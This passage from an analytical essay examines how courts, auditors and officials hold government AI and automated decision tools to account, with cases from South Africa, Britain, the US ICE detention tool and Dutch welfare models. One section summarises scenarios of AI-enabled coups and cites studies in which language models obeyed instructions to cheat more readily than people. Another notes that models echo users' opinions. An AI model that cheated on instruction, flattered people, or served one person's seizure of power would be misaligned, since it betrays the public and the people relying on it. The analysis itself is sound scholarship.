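The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) that any bank deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received for someone else. The number of grant recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although a stricter income limit probably explains part of this.

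In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. It also ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise the income limit. The government appealed. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the organisations that brought the case put the databases' error rate at 33 percent and said that the government rejected 99 percent of applicants' appeals. A rejection rate that high could mean that the first decisions were nearly all correct, or that the appeal repeats the same checks.

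At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the judges questioned whether people who cannot afford a phone should have to apply online. The Treasury warned that the High Court's order could cost up to 139 billion rand a year (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people receive the grant, and the government is waiting for the ruling before it finalises a permanent replacement.

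### What an official has to find out

British courts can also overturn a decision because the official did not find out enough before making it. An official must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. This duty to inquire comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select their pupils, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out its predecessor's plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. But he had not found out whether the council could manage without their help, and the House of Lords ruled against him.

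Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty applies to officials who use AI recommendations. An official who relies substantially on a recommendation would have to check the facts of the case and know whether the system is suitable and reliable. This matters because the specific safeguards for automated decisions in Article 22C of Britain's data protection law do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) points out that automation bias is most relevant when an official works alongside an automated process.

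The duty is fairly weak in practice. The agency largely decides how much to inquire, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable agency could have thought it had enough information. Huq considers this standard sufficient, because once an official depends on a system, its reliability becomes central to the decision. Paul Craig, an administrative law scholar whom Huq cites, questions this and suggests stricter review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Craig's doubt seems justified, because an agency could probably pass the lenient test by citing the vendor's figure for average accuracy, which may hide a high error rate in unusual cases.

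The Court of Appeal has already required more under a different law. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police's use of facial recognition to look for wanted people in crowds. In 2020 the court found the legal framework insufficient and ruled that the police had not met their duty to consider equality, as the UK Human Rights Blog reports. The vendor would not release details of its training data, so the police could not use them to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court held that commercial confidentiality did not excuse the police from this duty. If courts treated the Tameside duty the same way, an agency could not rely on a tool whose vendor refused to let anyone test it.

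### Parliaments and audit offices

Parliaments and audit offices, unlike courts, can start an investigation themselves and look at a tool's whole record. A parliamentary committee can question ministers and call for documents, and parliament can change the law or withhold money. But legislators first need to know that a tool exists.

In 2017 the New York City Council became the first American legislature to pass an algorithmic transparency law, which required a review of the city's automated systems. Bunnell's *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms* concludes that such measures have largely failed to change how governments use algorithms. In New York, the task force responsible for the review never received a full list of the city's tools.

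The British government has a public register of algorithmic tools, but it held only 33 records in January 2025, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. Government departments must now publish records on it. The full extent of the benefits department's tools is still not publicly known, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers.

National audit offices can usually question an agency's staff and demand its files and data. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked their crime-prediction system for bias. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that 15 of 20 agencies had submitted incomplete or inaccurate lists of their AI uses.

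Britain's National Audit Office reviewed the use of a tool after people had lost their visas because of its results. The testing company ETS used voice-recognition software, followed by human listeners, to find out whether foreign students had sent someone else to take their English test. It classed 97 percent of about 58,000 tests as invalid or questionable. The auditors reported in 2019 that the Home Office had acted on these results without first getting an expert opinion on the voice evidence. In 2022 the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, held that the government's evidence, which by then included expert opinion, was strong enough to require an answer from the accused students. The ruling therefore does not show that the Home Office had been right to act without that opinion.

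These reviews, like the British audits Michael Power described, mostly test an agency's controls, so the three Dutch algorithms that passed may still be inaccurate. An audit office usually cannot reverse a decision, so it depends on a parliament, a court or the agency itself to act on its findings.

### The double black box

Outside review is hardest in national security. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the problem a "double black box" (summarised in Rozenshtein 2025, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*). The inner box is an AI system whose output even its designers cannot fully explain. The outer box is official secrecy, which hides how the military and intelligence agencies use the system. Congress then depends on the government for the information it needs to oversee the government, and judges may be unable to see the evidence at all. Some operations also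 finish within milliseconds, so they can only be reviewed afterwards.

Reviewing a decision may require both access to classified information and the expertise to understand the system. A member of Congress may have access to classified files but not understand the system, while an outside expert who could understand it may not have access. The unpublished inquiry into the Minab strike shows how much secrecy alone can conceal.

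Judges have sometimes been able to examine both a secret program and the automated tool it used. The U.S. Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, had allowed the National Security Agency to collect Americans' phone records but to search them only for numbers reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. In 2009 the court learned that the agency was automatically comparing new records with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met this condition. The agency explained that no single person had fully understood the system. For several months afterward, the agency generally had to get the court's approval for each number it wanted to search.

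The court could therefore impose a real restraint, but it learned of the problem only because the government reported it, more than two years after the court first approved the collection. This supports Deeks's concern about dependence on the government, but not the stronger claim that oversight of secret systems is impossible.

### Do courts defer to tools?

The rulings suggest that judges lacking the means to examine a tool is a more common problem than judges trusting it more than they would an official. In *Loomis*, the justices asked questions that the lawyers could not answer. In Idaho and the Horizon litigation, judges had internal records and witnesses, and they were highly critical. Houston won on whether its scores were rational, but the court applied the same lenient test it would apply to a rating scheme run by school principals.

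There are exceptions. The English presumption deliberately favours computers, because the party relying on one does not have to prove that it worked. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court also allowed more secrecy than the U.S. Supreme Court had in *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), which overturned a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence had not fully seen. It distinguished that case because Loomis could see his score and the answers about his record. However, his lawyer could have asked a human assessor how they had weighed those answers, and could have challenged the reply, which might have been inaccurate.

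Courts can do more about secrecy than about complexity, because a judge can order a company to disclose a secret but may need experts to assess a complex model. Agencies that use automated tools may also leave too thin a record for a court to review, according to work by Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron cited in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026).

No one appears to have reliably measured whether courts overturn tool-assisted decisions less often than similar decisions made by officials alone. Published rulings cannot settle this, because they come from cases brought by people who knew that a tool was involved and could get a lawyer. If fewer appeals succeeded after an agency adopted a tool, the cause could be either better decisions or more deferential judges. To distinguish between these, independent experts could reassess a random sample of decisions made with and without the tool.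 Researchers could then compare how often appeals corrected the mistakes in each group.

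## Does automation remove the check that officials place on their leaders?

Courts and auditors usually act after a decision, but a leader first has to find people to carry it out. A minister who wants to use tax audits against political opponents needs staff to draw up a list, open the cases and defend them in court. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly, interpret the order narrowly or tell a journalist. Software that did their work would do none of this unless somebody had designed it to.

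A single leaker can be enough to expose an order. Suppose 100 officials know about an unlawful plan, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If only five people know, it falls to about 5 percent. But a leader can replace one official who refuses to carry out a plan, so stopping it usually takes many refusals or a shortage of replacements. Automation could weaken both kinds of resistance, since fewer people would know about the plan and software could replace those who refused. Real officials don't act independently, though, and leaders already try to pick loyal ones.

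### Control of the American executive branch

The American version of this argument concerns the "unitary executive", the theory that the president must control everything the executive branch does because the Constitution gives executive power to one person. Lawyers have mostly disputed whether the president may fire officials. Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, argues that practical limits mattered more, since one person cannot supervise nearly 3 million employees in some 400 agencies. Harry Truman predicted that "nothing will happen" when Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, gave orders from the Oval Office.

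Part of Rozenshtein's case rests on tools already in use. In January 2025 the Trump administration sent federal employees an email with the subject "Fork in the Road", which set out new demands and offered them a way to resign. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, used Meta's language model Llama 2 to sort the replies. It later asked employees what they had accomplished each week and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein infers that the same technique could search employees' messages for signs of disloyalty. That is technically plausible, but sorting replies is a much simpler task, and the example does not show that anyone has used AI to find dissenters.

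Rozenshtein describes a hypothetical model called "TrumpGPT", trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, which would check every government memo against the president's likely wishes. A president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could supply a presidential "opinion" on all the others, even the labelling of organic food. The president would confirm a sample of its answers from time to time.

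Rozenshtein thinks this is possible with current tools or will be within a few years. Language models can compare a memo with a list of priorities. In this scenario, that would make quiet resistance easier to detect and therefore riskier for officials, but leaders would still need officials to write the memos and carry out the decisions.

Automated enforcement would take away more of officials' discretion. Agencies do not have enough staff to pursue every violation, so officials choose which ones to pursue, and American courts rarely review those choices. Rozenshtein describes a system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and generates an enforcement action against each of them. Punishment would become much harsher without any change in the law, because Congress set severe penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor cases. The system would still need officers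 to make the arrests.

### A workforce that could not refuse

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ask what would happen if AI could do the work of the soldiers and civil servants whose support even dictators now have to earn and keep. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as military planning and public administration, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. If AI systems did this work and obeyed one person, that person could seize power without winning over anybody else.

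The three do not expect AI systems to obey every order by default, because lawmakers and the public would press for systems that follow the law. They give several reasons why this pressure might fail. Heads of state have legitimate authority over the armed forces, so a demand for obedience would sound reasonable. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. In one of their scenarios, a military trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but gives them no clear rule for conflicts between the two. A government at war might deploy such robots before anyone had decided which should take priority.

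Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that all of this requires AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. AI has advanced quickly since then, but their argument also requires armies and ministries to have replaced many people with AI, and none has yet done so. They point out that a coup would not require a fully automated army, since a few battalions have been enough in the past when other forces did not intervene. The scenarios describe how a leader might stop depending on people, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely that is.

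Some experimental evidence suggests that software refuses orders less often than people do. In the die-roll studies by Köbis and colleagues described earlier, language models obeyed written instructions to cheat far more often than human agents did, though developers can train newer models to refuse more. A deeper difference is that copies of one model will probably all react to an order in much the same way, whereas officials each have their own conscience. Whether the copies refuse then depends largely on the people who design and configure the model. In large automated agencies, discretion has already moved from officials to these people.

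### Peterson's model of an inherited review system

A government that builds a careful system for reviewing its own decisions could also make abuse easier for a later government. Peterson makes this argument with a three-stage mathematical model.

In the first stage, laws and institutions set the safeguards, such as how quickly a court can reverse a bad decision. In the second, a well-meaning government starts to use AI for official work. A language model's judgement that an action is "probably lawful" is hard to defend in court, so the agency uses set thresholds, standard reasons and written records to turn each judgement into either a pass or a flag for further review. Peterson uses "codification", *s*, for the degree of standardisation, which runs from 0 to 1. Scale, *x*, is the share of official decisions that go through the system. Staff can examine only so many doubtful cases by hand,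 so a larger scale also pushes the agency towards more codification.

In the third stage, a new government inherits the system and may want to escape the limits on its power. Some of the actions it might take are clearly lawful or clearly unlawful, but many are open to dispute. Suppose it wants a regulator to harass its opponents. Without the system, it would have to persuade many officials to interpret the rules selectively, and one of them might refuse or leak the plan. With the system, the government can draft an enforcement policy that falls mainly on its opponents, see whether the system flags it, then reword it and try again. Because the standards are stable, what the government learns in one agency may work in another.

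The chance that at least one harmful measure passes and lasts long enough to matter is

p = 1 − exp[−(μ₀ + η·x·s)]

Here exp means the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. The government's vulnerability without the system is μ₀, and η is how strongly scale and codification add to it. Better safeguards reduce both. If we are willing to accept a chance of at most *c*, the system becomes too risky when its scale exceeds

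x* = [−ln(1 − c) − μ₀] ÷ (η·s)

As an invented example, suppose μ₀ is 0.05, η is 1 and *s* is 0.6. If we accept a 25 percent chance of abuse, the threshold is about 40 percent of official decisions. It falls to 24 percent with full codification (*s* = 1).

Codification also has a benefit, because records and fixed rules make open lawbreaking easier to detect. Let F₀ be the chance that open abuse succeeds. Peterson assumes that F₀ falls as codification rises, but by less and less, since the first rules and records stop the most blatant violations. The chance that either open or disguised abuse succeeds is

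F = 1 − (1 − F₀)·exp[−(μ₀ + η·x·s)]

More codification starts to do harm when (1 − F₀)·η·x exceeds the rate at which F₀ is falling. The table continues the example, with half of all decisions going through the system and F₀ equal to 0.6·(1 − s)².

| Codification (*s*) | Open abuse succeeds | Disguised abuse succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 18% | 42% |
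| 0.6 | 10% | 30% | 36% |
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42% |

In this example, the risk is lowest at a codification of about 0.6, but full codification is still much safer than none. The model therefore gives a reason to be careful about the last steps of a reform, when most open abuse has already become difficult, but no reason to go back to undocumented decisions.

Governments may cross the threshold even if nobody weakens a safeguard. In the model, the adopting government weighs the savings from automation against the risk of a bad successor. It automates more when pressure to cut costs rises. Later governments rarely rebuild their systems from scratch, so part of the risk can remain after the pressure has passed.

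The main result depends on codification making the boundary easier to learn without removing too many disputed cases. Peterson accepts that the harmful effect could disappear if clearer rules removed enough of these cases. The model also treats each opportunity for abuse as separate, but a trick that works in one agency may work in several, which would increase the risk.

According to Peterson, records that outsiders can inspect reduce the risk, while uniform approval standards that insiders can test increase it. In practice a reform usually brings both. The effect should be weaker where AI only gives advice, or where the people proposing a measure cannot keep resubmitting it. Nobody has measured μ₀ or η for a real government, so we cannot use the model to judge whether any country is near the threshold. Researchers could, however, test its prediction that after a change of government, disputed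 measures will pass review more often in agencies with more automated and standardised review.

### The immigration detention tool

In a documented American case, a new government could change the settings of the system it inherited, so it did not have to learn what the system would approve. Since 2012, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain the people it arrests. The program scores each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding. It could originally recommend detention or release, or leave the choice to a supervisor. The Obama administration hoped it would nudge officers towards detaining fewer low-risk people.

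Many officers resisted the tool. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016 and found that officers objected more often to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones. The administration repeatedly edited the tool to reduce disagreement, and officers used 19 versions in those years. In the year after the 2012 election, their rate of dissent fell from 30 percent to a little over 15 percent, although the tool stayed the same. Before the 2016 election, when the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump, the rate rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent.

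The scores gradually came to have less to do with risk. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) describes how the Obama administration rewrote the scoring in February 2015 to match its new enforcement priorities. Anyone who had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014 received 14 points for that alone, and 9 points meant a high risk of absconding. Family, a home and other local ties could take off at most six points, and a record of absconding no longer counted. The "high flight risk" rating that an officer saw might therefore reflect little more than the date a person entered.

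Outsiders could hardly challenge these changes. Evans and Koulish needed four years and a lawsuit to get the scoring rules. Immigration judges who reviewed ICE's detention decisions did not see the tool's output, so the agency never had to defend it to them.

On 5 June 2017, under the Trump administration, ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release. It also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, and the tool began to recommend detention in more than 90 percent of cases. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) compared decisions shortly before and after that date. Releases, including those on bail, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. If the tool covered about 400,000 people a year, as Evans and Koulish's figures suggest, that drop would mean roughly 20,000 more people detained each year.

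The officers did little to offset the change. Hausman found that they overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to reverse those overrides. Officers had previously rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release people, but almost none of its recommendations to detain them. An ICE officer answers to a supervisor, unlike a judge setting bail, which may explain part of this deference.

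The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, confirmed the change in a statement that Defense One (2018) reported about a year later. It said it had removed the option in order to match the president's executive order on border security. ICE spokesman Matthew Bourke said the tool could still leave the decision to an officer, according to the ABA Journal.

This is good evidence that leaders can change thousands of decisions by editing a program, without openly changing the rules. It is weaker evidence that software overcame officials' resistance. The new settings pushed officers in a direction most of them already favoured, whereas Obama's attempt to use the same tool for leniency met resistance and ended in concessions. The executive order was also public. ICE could have sent its officers a memo instead of editing the program, and Hausman's study does not show how much a memo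 alone would have achieved.

A lawsuit in New York also suggests that the settings were only part of the cause. Detainees sued over what they called an unannounced policy of releasing nobody. According to their complaint, summarised in *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), the local ICE office had released almost half of low-risk people in 2013 and 2014, but only about 2 percent between mid-2017 and September 2019. That fall was far larger than the one Hausman measured nationally. On 31 March 2020, Judge Alvin Hellerstein ordered the office to return to individual assessments (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Velesaca v. Decker*).

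The two sides settled in 2022, but the detainees' lawyers went back to court in March 2025, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. A judge then found that the office had not complied. From March 2022 to February 2025, it had released people in 0.8 percent of cases and set bail in another 0.4 percent, Newsday reported. Joe Biden was president for nearly all of that time, so a practice that grew under his predecessor continued under him, despite a settlement that required the office to change.

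### Should officials be able to resist?

The resistance to Obama's policy is an awkward example for those who see official resistance as a protection, because unelected officers were opposing an elected president. If officials can quietly defeat a lawful policy, people cannot use their votes to change what the government does. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), observing that only the president and vice president are elected by the whole nation. On this view, software that faithfully applies the president's wishes would make government more democratic. Presidents would also find it harder to blame failures on disobedient staff.

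Rozenshtein rejects this reasoning and argues that professional independence and expert dissent may be what protects Americans from tyranny. But the democratic argument seems right about many ordinary policy choices. How strictly officers enforce a law, within legal limits, should not depend on whether they like the president.

This argument is much less convincing when the order is unlawful. Officials must also obey statutes, so refusing an illegal order can protect the choices of elected legislators. The argument also fails for something like TrumpGPT's opinions on subjects the president has never considered, because voters cannot sensibly judge a president for a choice the president did not make.

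Officials are not reliable protectors of the public either. In 1942 American soldiers and civil servants removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes and put them in camps. In the Robodebt case, officials hid legal objections from the Cabinet and kept demanding money that people did not owe. Officials who resist are most useful when their values are better than their leaders', and leaders have much influence over who becomes an official.

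A well-designed AI system might sometimes be a better check than human officials, since a firm rule against helping with illegal orders would apply to every copy, including those working for ambitious generals. Forethought recommends such a rule and says that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. However, human officials can recognise an abuse that nobody thought to prohibit.

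### Leaders who depend on what they are shown

Leaders who no longer depend on officials to carry out orders would still depend on someone or something for information. Niu argues that rulers can lose real power through this dependence while keeping their formal authority, and calls this "the Chancellor Trap". The name comes from Chinese imperial history, in which the people who handled an emperor's documents often gained control over his decisions.

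Rulers who punish bad news have trouble finding out what is happening in their own countries, partly because people are afraid to contradict them. In the third century BC, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, and Zhao Gao later had those who had called it a deer prosecuted. He learned from this who was loyal to him, and afterwards nobody dared to correct him. Niu connects the story to the economist Timur Kuran's work on preference falsification, in which people publicly misstate their views because being honest is too risky.

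Officials who control the order in which a leader sees documents can have a similar effect without lying. Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages because the regular bureaucracy was slow. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. If a report of famine reached him only after he had approved a military campaign, it could not affect that decision.

The Ming case most closely resembles a leader automating government to control it. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of chief minister to take all executive power for himself. No one person could read all the paperwork, so secretaries later began to attach a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could approve a draft with a stroke of red ink, but if he rejected it, somebody had to work out a new answer. Abolishing the post had therefore made emperors dependent on the secretaries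 who wrote the drafts.

Language models can now draft briefings, and search software can choose which documents the models use. A minister who reads a fluent briefing does not see what the software left out. Language models also tend to agree with opinions the user has expressed, so a leader who asks whether a favourite policy will work may just get encouragement.

These are analogies, and Niu does not measure how often any of this happens to modern leaders. Zhao Gao was pursuing power for himself, while a briefing system may mislead by accident. Software could also help a leader learn about problems that subordinates hide. In Australia, a manager stopped a brief about the Robodebt pilot before it reached the head of the department. A tool that searched complaints and internal reports directly might have turned up the same facts, though this would help only a leader who wanted to know them.

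Niu's argument and one of Rozenshtein's own scenarios both weaken the idea that automation simply gives leaders more control. In the scenario, a foreign military's AI probes the control systems of the American power grid. American military software judges this to be preparation for a later attack and disrupts the foreign military's networks within three minutes. The president learns of it afterward, over breakfast. A loss of control like this would not restore the check that officials once provided, because no official who could have objected took part in the decision either. Their absence could also leave the leader worse informed, since the officials best placed to refuse an order are often the ones who know what is going wrong.

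## When do automated tools make powerful people easier to hold to account?

Officials can restrain their leaders, but they also make decisions that others cannot fully reconstruct afterwards, and sometimes they cannot do so themselves. When an agency replaces part of their judgement with software, outsiders may be able to test it by running it on thousands of cases, comparing results between groups, and changing one fact in a file to see whether the result changes. Whether this makes the people in charge more accountable depends on who is allowed to run such tests and what happens afterwards.

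### Hidden human reasons

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, make this argument about decisions that pick people from a pool, such as hiring. If a firm hires few women, a court has to find out why. The manager may lie, or may sincerely give a reason that played no part in the decision. Hiring managers in one eye-tracking study looked at each CV for an average of six seconds, so there may be little reasoning to recover.

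Researchers can use court records to find patterns in human decisions, but less precisely than they can for an automated tool. Manchanda and colleagues analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. These magistrates can release a defendant on a promise to return or require money first. The researchers matched cases with similar charges, ages and criminal records. The same magistrate decided two similar cases the same way 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed about 55 percent of the time.

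The records omit facts such as how badly a victim was hurt, so cases that match on paper may have differed in court. But missing facts would lower agreement in both comparisons, so they do not easily explain the gap between them. The outcome probably depends heavily on which magistrate hears the case. It is less certain that each magistrate follows a simple rule. Small decision trees reproduced at least 85 percent of the decisions of 17 magistrates, but only after the researchers removed the 18 percent of cases that no good model could predict.

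An auditor can test software more directly by running it, even though reading the code of a complex tool may not reveal what it will do. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the program that scores new applicants from the program that learns from past cases to build the scoring program. With access to both, an auditor can trace a gap between groups to choices that people made: which outcome to predict, which facts to supply and which past cases to learn from. Any remaining gap comes from differences that existed before anyone applied, such as unequal schooling.

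Suppose a police force uses a hiring tool trained to predict how many arrests an officer will make, and it recommends 30 percent of male applicants and 20 percent of female applicants. An auditor retrains it to predict good relations with residents as well, and the figures become 28 and 24 percent. The choice to predict only arrests therefore accounts for six points of the ten-point gap, and the manager who made that choice can be asked to defend it. If several choices interact, the amount attributed to each can depend on the order in which the auditor changes them. The comparison still helps with the problem of many hands, because it connects a result to a particular choice instead of to the organisation as a whole.

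### Changing one fact in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used machine learning to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation, obtained the 2020–21 model, the code that built it and the records of about 12,700 people used to train it. The model combined 500 small decision trees to turn 315 facts about a person into a risk score between 0 and 1. The journalists treated the highest-scoring 10 percent as flagged, as the city had done in its own evaluation.

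To test the effect of gender, they made two copies of the records. They listed everyone as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other, and left the other facts alone. They then ran the model on both. For a person *i* whose other facts are xᵢ, the effect of gender on the score *s* is

Δᵢ = s(woman, xᵢ) − s(man, xᵢ)

The average effect was almost 0.02, which was enough to move many people across the threshold. The model flagged about 9 percent of the files when they described men and 11.3 percent when they described women, which made a woman 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as an otherwise identical man. The journalists tested other facts in the same way, sometimes changing several at once.

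| Change to the file | Chance of being flagged |
|---|---|
| Man to woman | 1.25 times as high |
| Language requirement passed to not passed | More than 1.5 times as high |
| Strong Dutch to poor Dutch (several facts) | 2.22 times as high |
| Single Dutch man to migrant mother (several facts) | More than 5 times as high |

Comparing the real groups gave different answers. Real women scored only 0.01 higher than real men, because other differences between them partly hid the effect of gender. Parents were about 1.7 times as common among flagged people as in the data overall, but most of that excess came from facts that tend to accompany parenthood, such as a past relationship. When the journalists changed everyone's record to show one child and left everything else the same, the share flagged was only 1.09 times the usual 10 percent.

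An auditor needs both kinds of comparison, because a model that never receives a person's gender will pass the changed-fact test, but Kleinberg and colleagues warn that it can still use other facts that correlate with gender.

Researchers can run a limited version of this test on people by giving officials identical files, as in the 1974 sentencing study, or invented files that differ in one fact. But an official would probably recognise the same file the second time, and nobody could assess 12,700 files twice for each of hundreds of facts. Such experiments can estimate the average bias of a group of officials, while the Rotterdam test measured the effect of gender on every file.

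The journalists' tests did not show which scores were wrong. The city withheld the records of who had broken the rules, so the journalists could not compare error rates between groups. Some altered files may also have described unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a small child. The journalists repeated their tests on artificial data and mostly found similar results.

The records also exposed choices the city had made. Its "fraud" label included unintentional violations. Some of the past cases came from investigations that targeted particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, although age affected the score more than any other fact and younger people scored higher. An interview with a caseworker would have revealed none of these choices, but the records made it possible to ask a city official to defend each one.

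### Arbitrary treatment and corruption

The American sentencing grid is still the best evidence that a fixed rule can reduce arbitrary treatment. While the grid was binding, it narrowed the differences between judges. Software would apply such a rule even more uniformly, but it could also consistently treat a whole group badly.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how Amsterdam compared Smart Check, a model that would choose which welfare applications to investigate, with the people it was meant to replace. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, excluding gender, nationality and age, and learned from 3,400 past investigations. In its first test, in May 2022, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly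 flag men than women.

The city then examined its caseworkers' decisions and found the opposite pattern, with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Engineers adjusted how much weight the model gave to different past cases, and it then wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. But a live pilot showed some biases, including one against women, and the city abandoned the tool, as the Pulitzer Center reports.

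The experiment is therefore poor evidence that tools are fairer than caseworkers, but better evidence that testing a tool can lead an agency to evaluate its own staff, which agencies rarely do. Abandoning Smart Check did not by itself address the bias the city had found in its caseworkers.

Software might also reduce corruption. Coglianese (2023), in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, argues that a tool has no private interests, so it will not neglect its work or favour a friend. This is plausible where a tool replaces a clerk who might ask for a bribe to approve a permit, but a dishonest applicant can still bribe whoever enters the data, sets the threshold or grants exceptions. Coglianese also argues that designers must state a tool's objective precisely, which could push legislators to say more clearly what they want an agency to do.

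Coglianese does not measure how much corruption automation prevents, and accepts that the benefit depends on designers being accountable to the public. This condition is hard to meet. For example, the agency behind the American immigration detention tool repeatedly rewrote its scoring out of public view.

### Software in the hands of overseers

Overseers can use machine learning to examine people as well as tools. A 2019 court settlement gives the public access to Harris County's bail data, and two members of the research team there also belong to an independent group monitoring the settlement. The team's models identified types of case in which particular magistrates tend to differ. For one pair of magistrates, the models gave opposite results in 94 percent of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. A monitor could use this to decide which hearings to review closely, although the disagreement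 is between models of the magistrates, and the magistrates themselves might not disagree about the same defendant.

Caputo wants courts, legislators and the public to use language models to ask questions about long government records and find the assumptions behind a decision. For routine decisions, such as benefit claims, he suggests estimating error rates from samples as well as appeals. Samples could reveal many errors that appeals miss. In the earlier example of wrongly issued debts, appeals suggested an error rate of 2 percent when the true rate was 40 percent. If reviewers correctly reassessed a random sample of 400 debts, their estimate would usually fall between 35 and 45 percent.

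Language models could make such reviews cheaper, but Caputo's proposals don't show that they already do. A legislator relying on a model's summary may show the same automation bias as an official relying on a model's recommendation. Caputo expects language models to help least with conflicts between values, where they could make a political choice look technical.

### When the argument fails

An automated tool can help restrain a powerful person only if outsiders can get the tool and its records, someone independent has the means to test it, and the findings have consequences. Kleinberg and colleagues say that without suitable safeguards, such as a duty to keep the training data and make it available, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

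The first obstacle to accountability is often getting information about the tool. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American nonprofit, requested records about Fraudcaster, which governments use to detect benefit fraud. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that many agencies never replied. Others released contracts that required the vendor to test the tool but resisted releasing the test results, calling them proprietary or confidential.

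The agencies are more to blame for this failure than the tool. Brauneis and Goodman (2018), in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, conclude that meaningful transparency requires governments to keep records of a tool's aims and testing, and contractors to tell the agency enough about how they built it, but does not usually require releasing secret code. Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, add that an agency can require disclosure in its contracts or develop tools itself.

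They are right that secrecy is usually a choice, but they set a low standard for explanation. In their view, American law requires an agency to explain only a tool's purpose, design and basic functioning. Coglianese's later chapter compares the agency to a food inspector, who must show that a thermometer is accurate but need not explain how it works. The comparison is weaker for a risk score, because nobody can check a person's risk as easily as a temperature. A general explanation would not have revealed the effect of gender in Rotterdam.

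Even there, access depended partly on luck. Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam provided its model. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included it in the code behind some charts. Amsterdam, which was then confident that its system was fair, immediately disclosed everything the journalists requested.

Sometimes an agency could examine its own system but doesn't. Rotterdam's code included a test for bias that the city told Lighthouse Reports it had never run, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Feathers reports that more than 30 Michigan legislators backed a bill in 2021 to have an independent expert audit the MiDAS unemployment system, but the bill never left committee. These were also institutional failures, because the tests were possible and nobody with authority insisted on them.

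Officials can also ignore a test. Australian officials launched Robodebt even though their department's own comparison had shown that debts calculated by averaging rarely matched those calculated by hand. The Dutch cities responded better. The Pulitzer Center reports that Rotterdam paused its model in 2021 after government-backed auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results.

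Some of the difficulty does lie in the tools. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, so an audit of one version might not apply to the next. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, points out in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Amsterdam's pilot supports this, because biases appeared with real applicants after the engineers thought they had corrected the model. Peterson also warns that officials could use repeated testing to learn which abuses will pass review.

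Testing a tool for bias also doesn't settle whether an agency should use it at all. Amsterdam consulted a council of 15 people, including benefit recipients and their advocates, who persuaded the city to remove age and several other facts from the model. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The council could only advise, and the city went ahead with the pilot.

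## Does requiring a human reviewer preserve the check?

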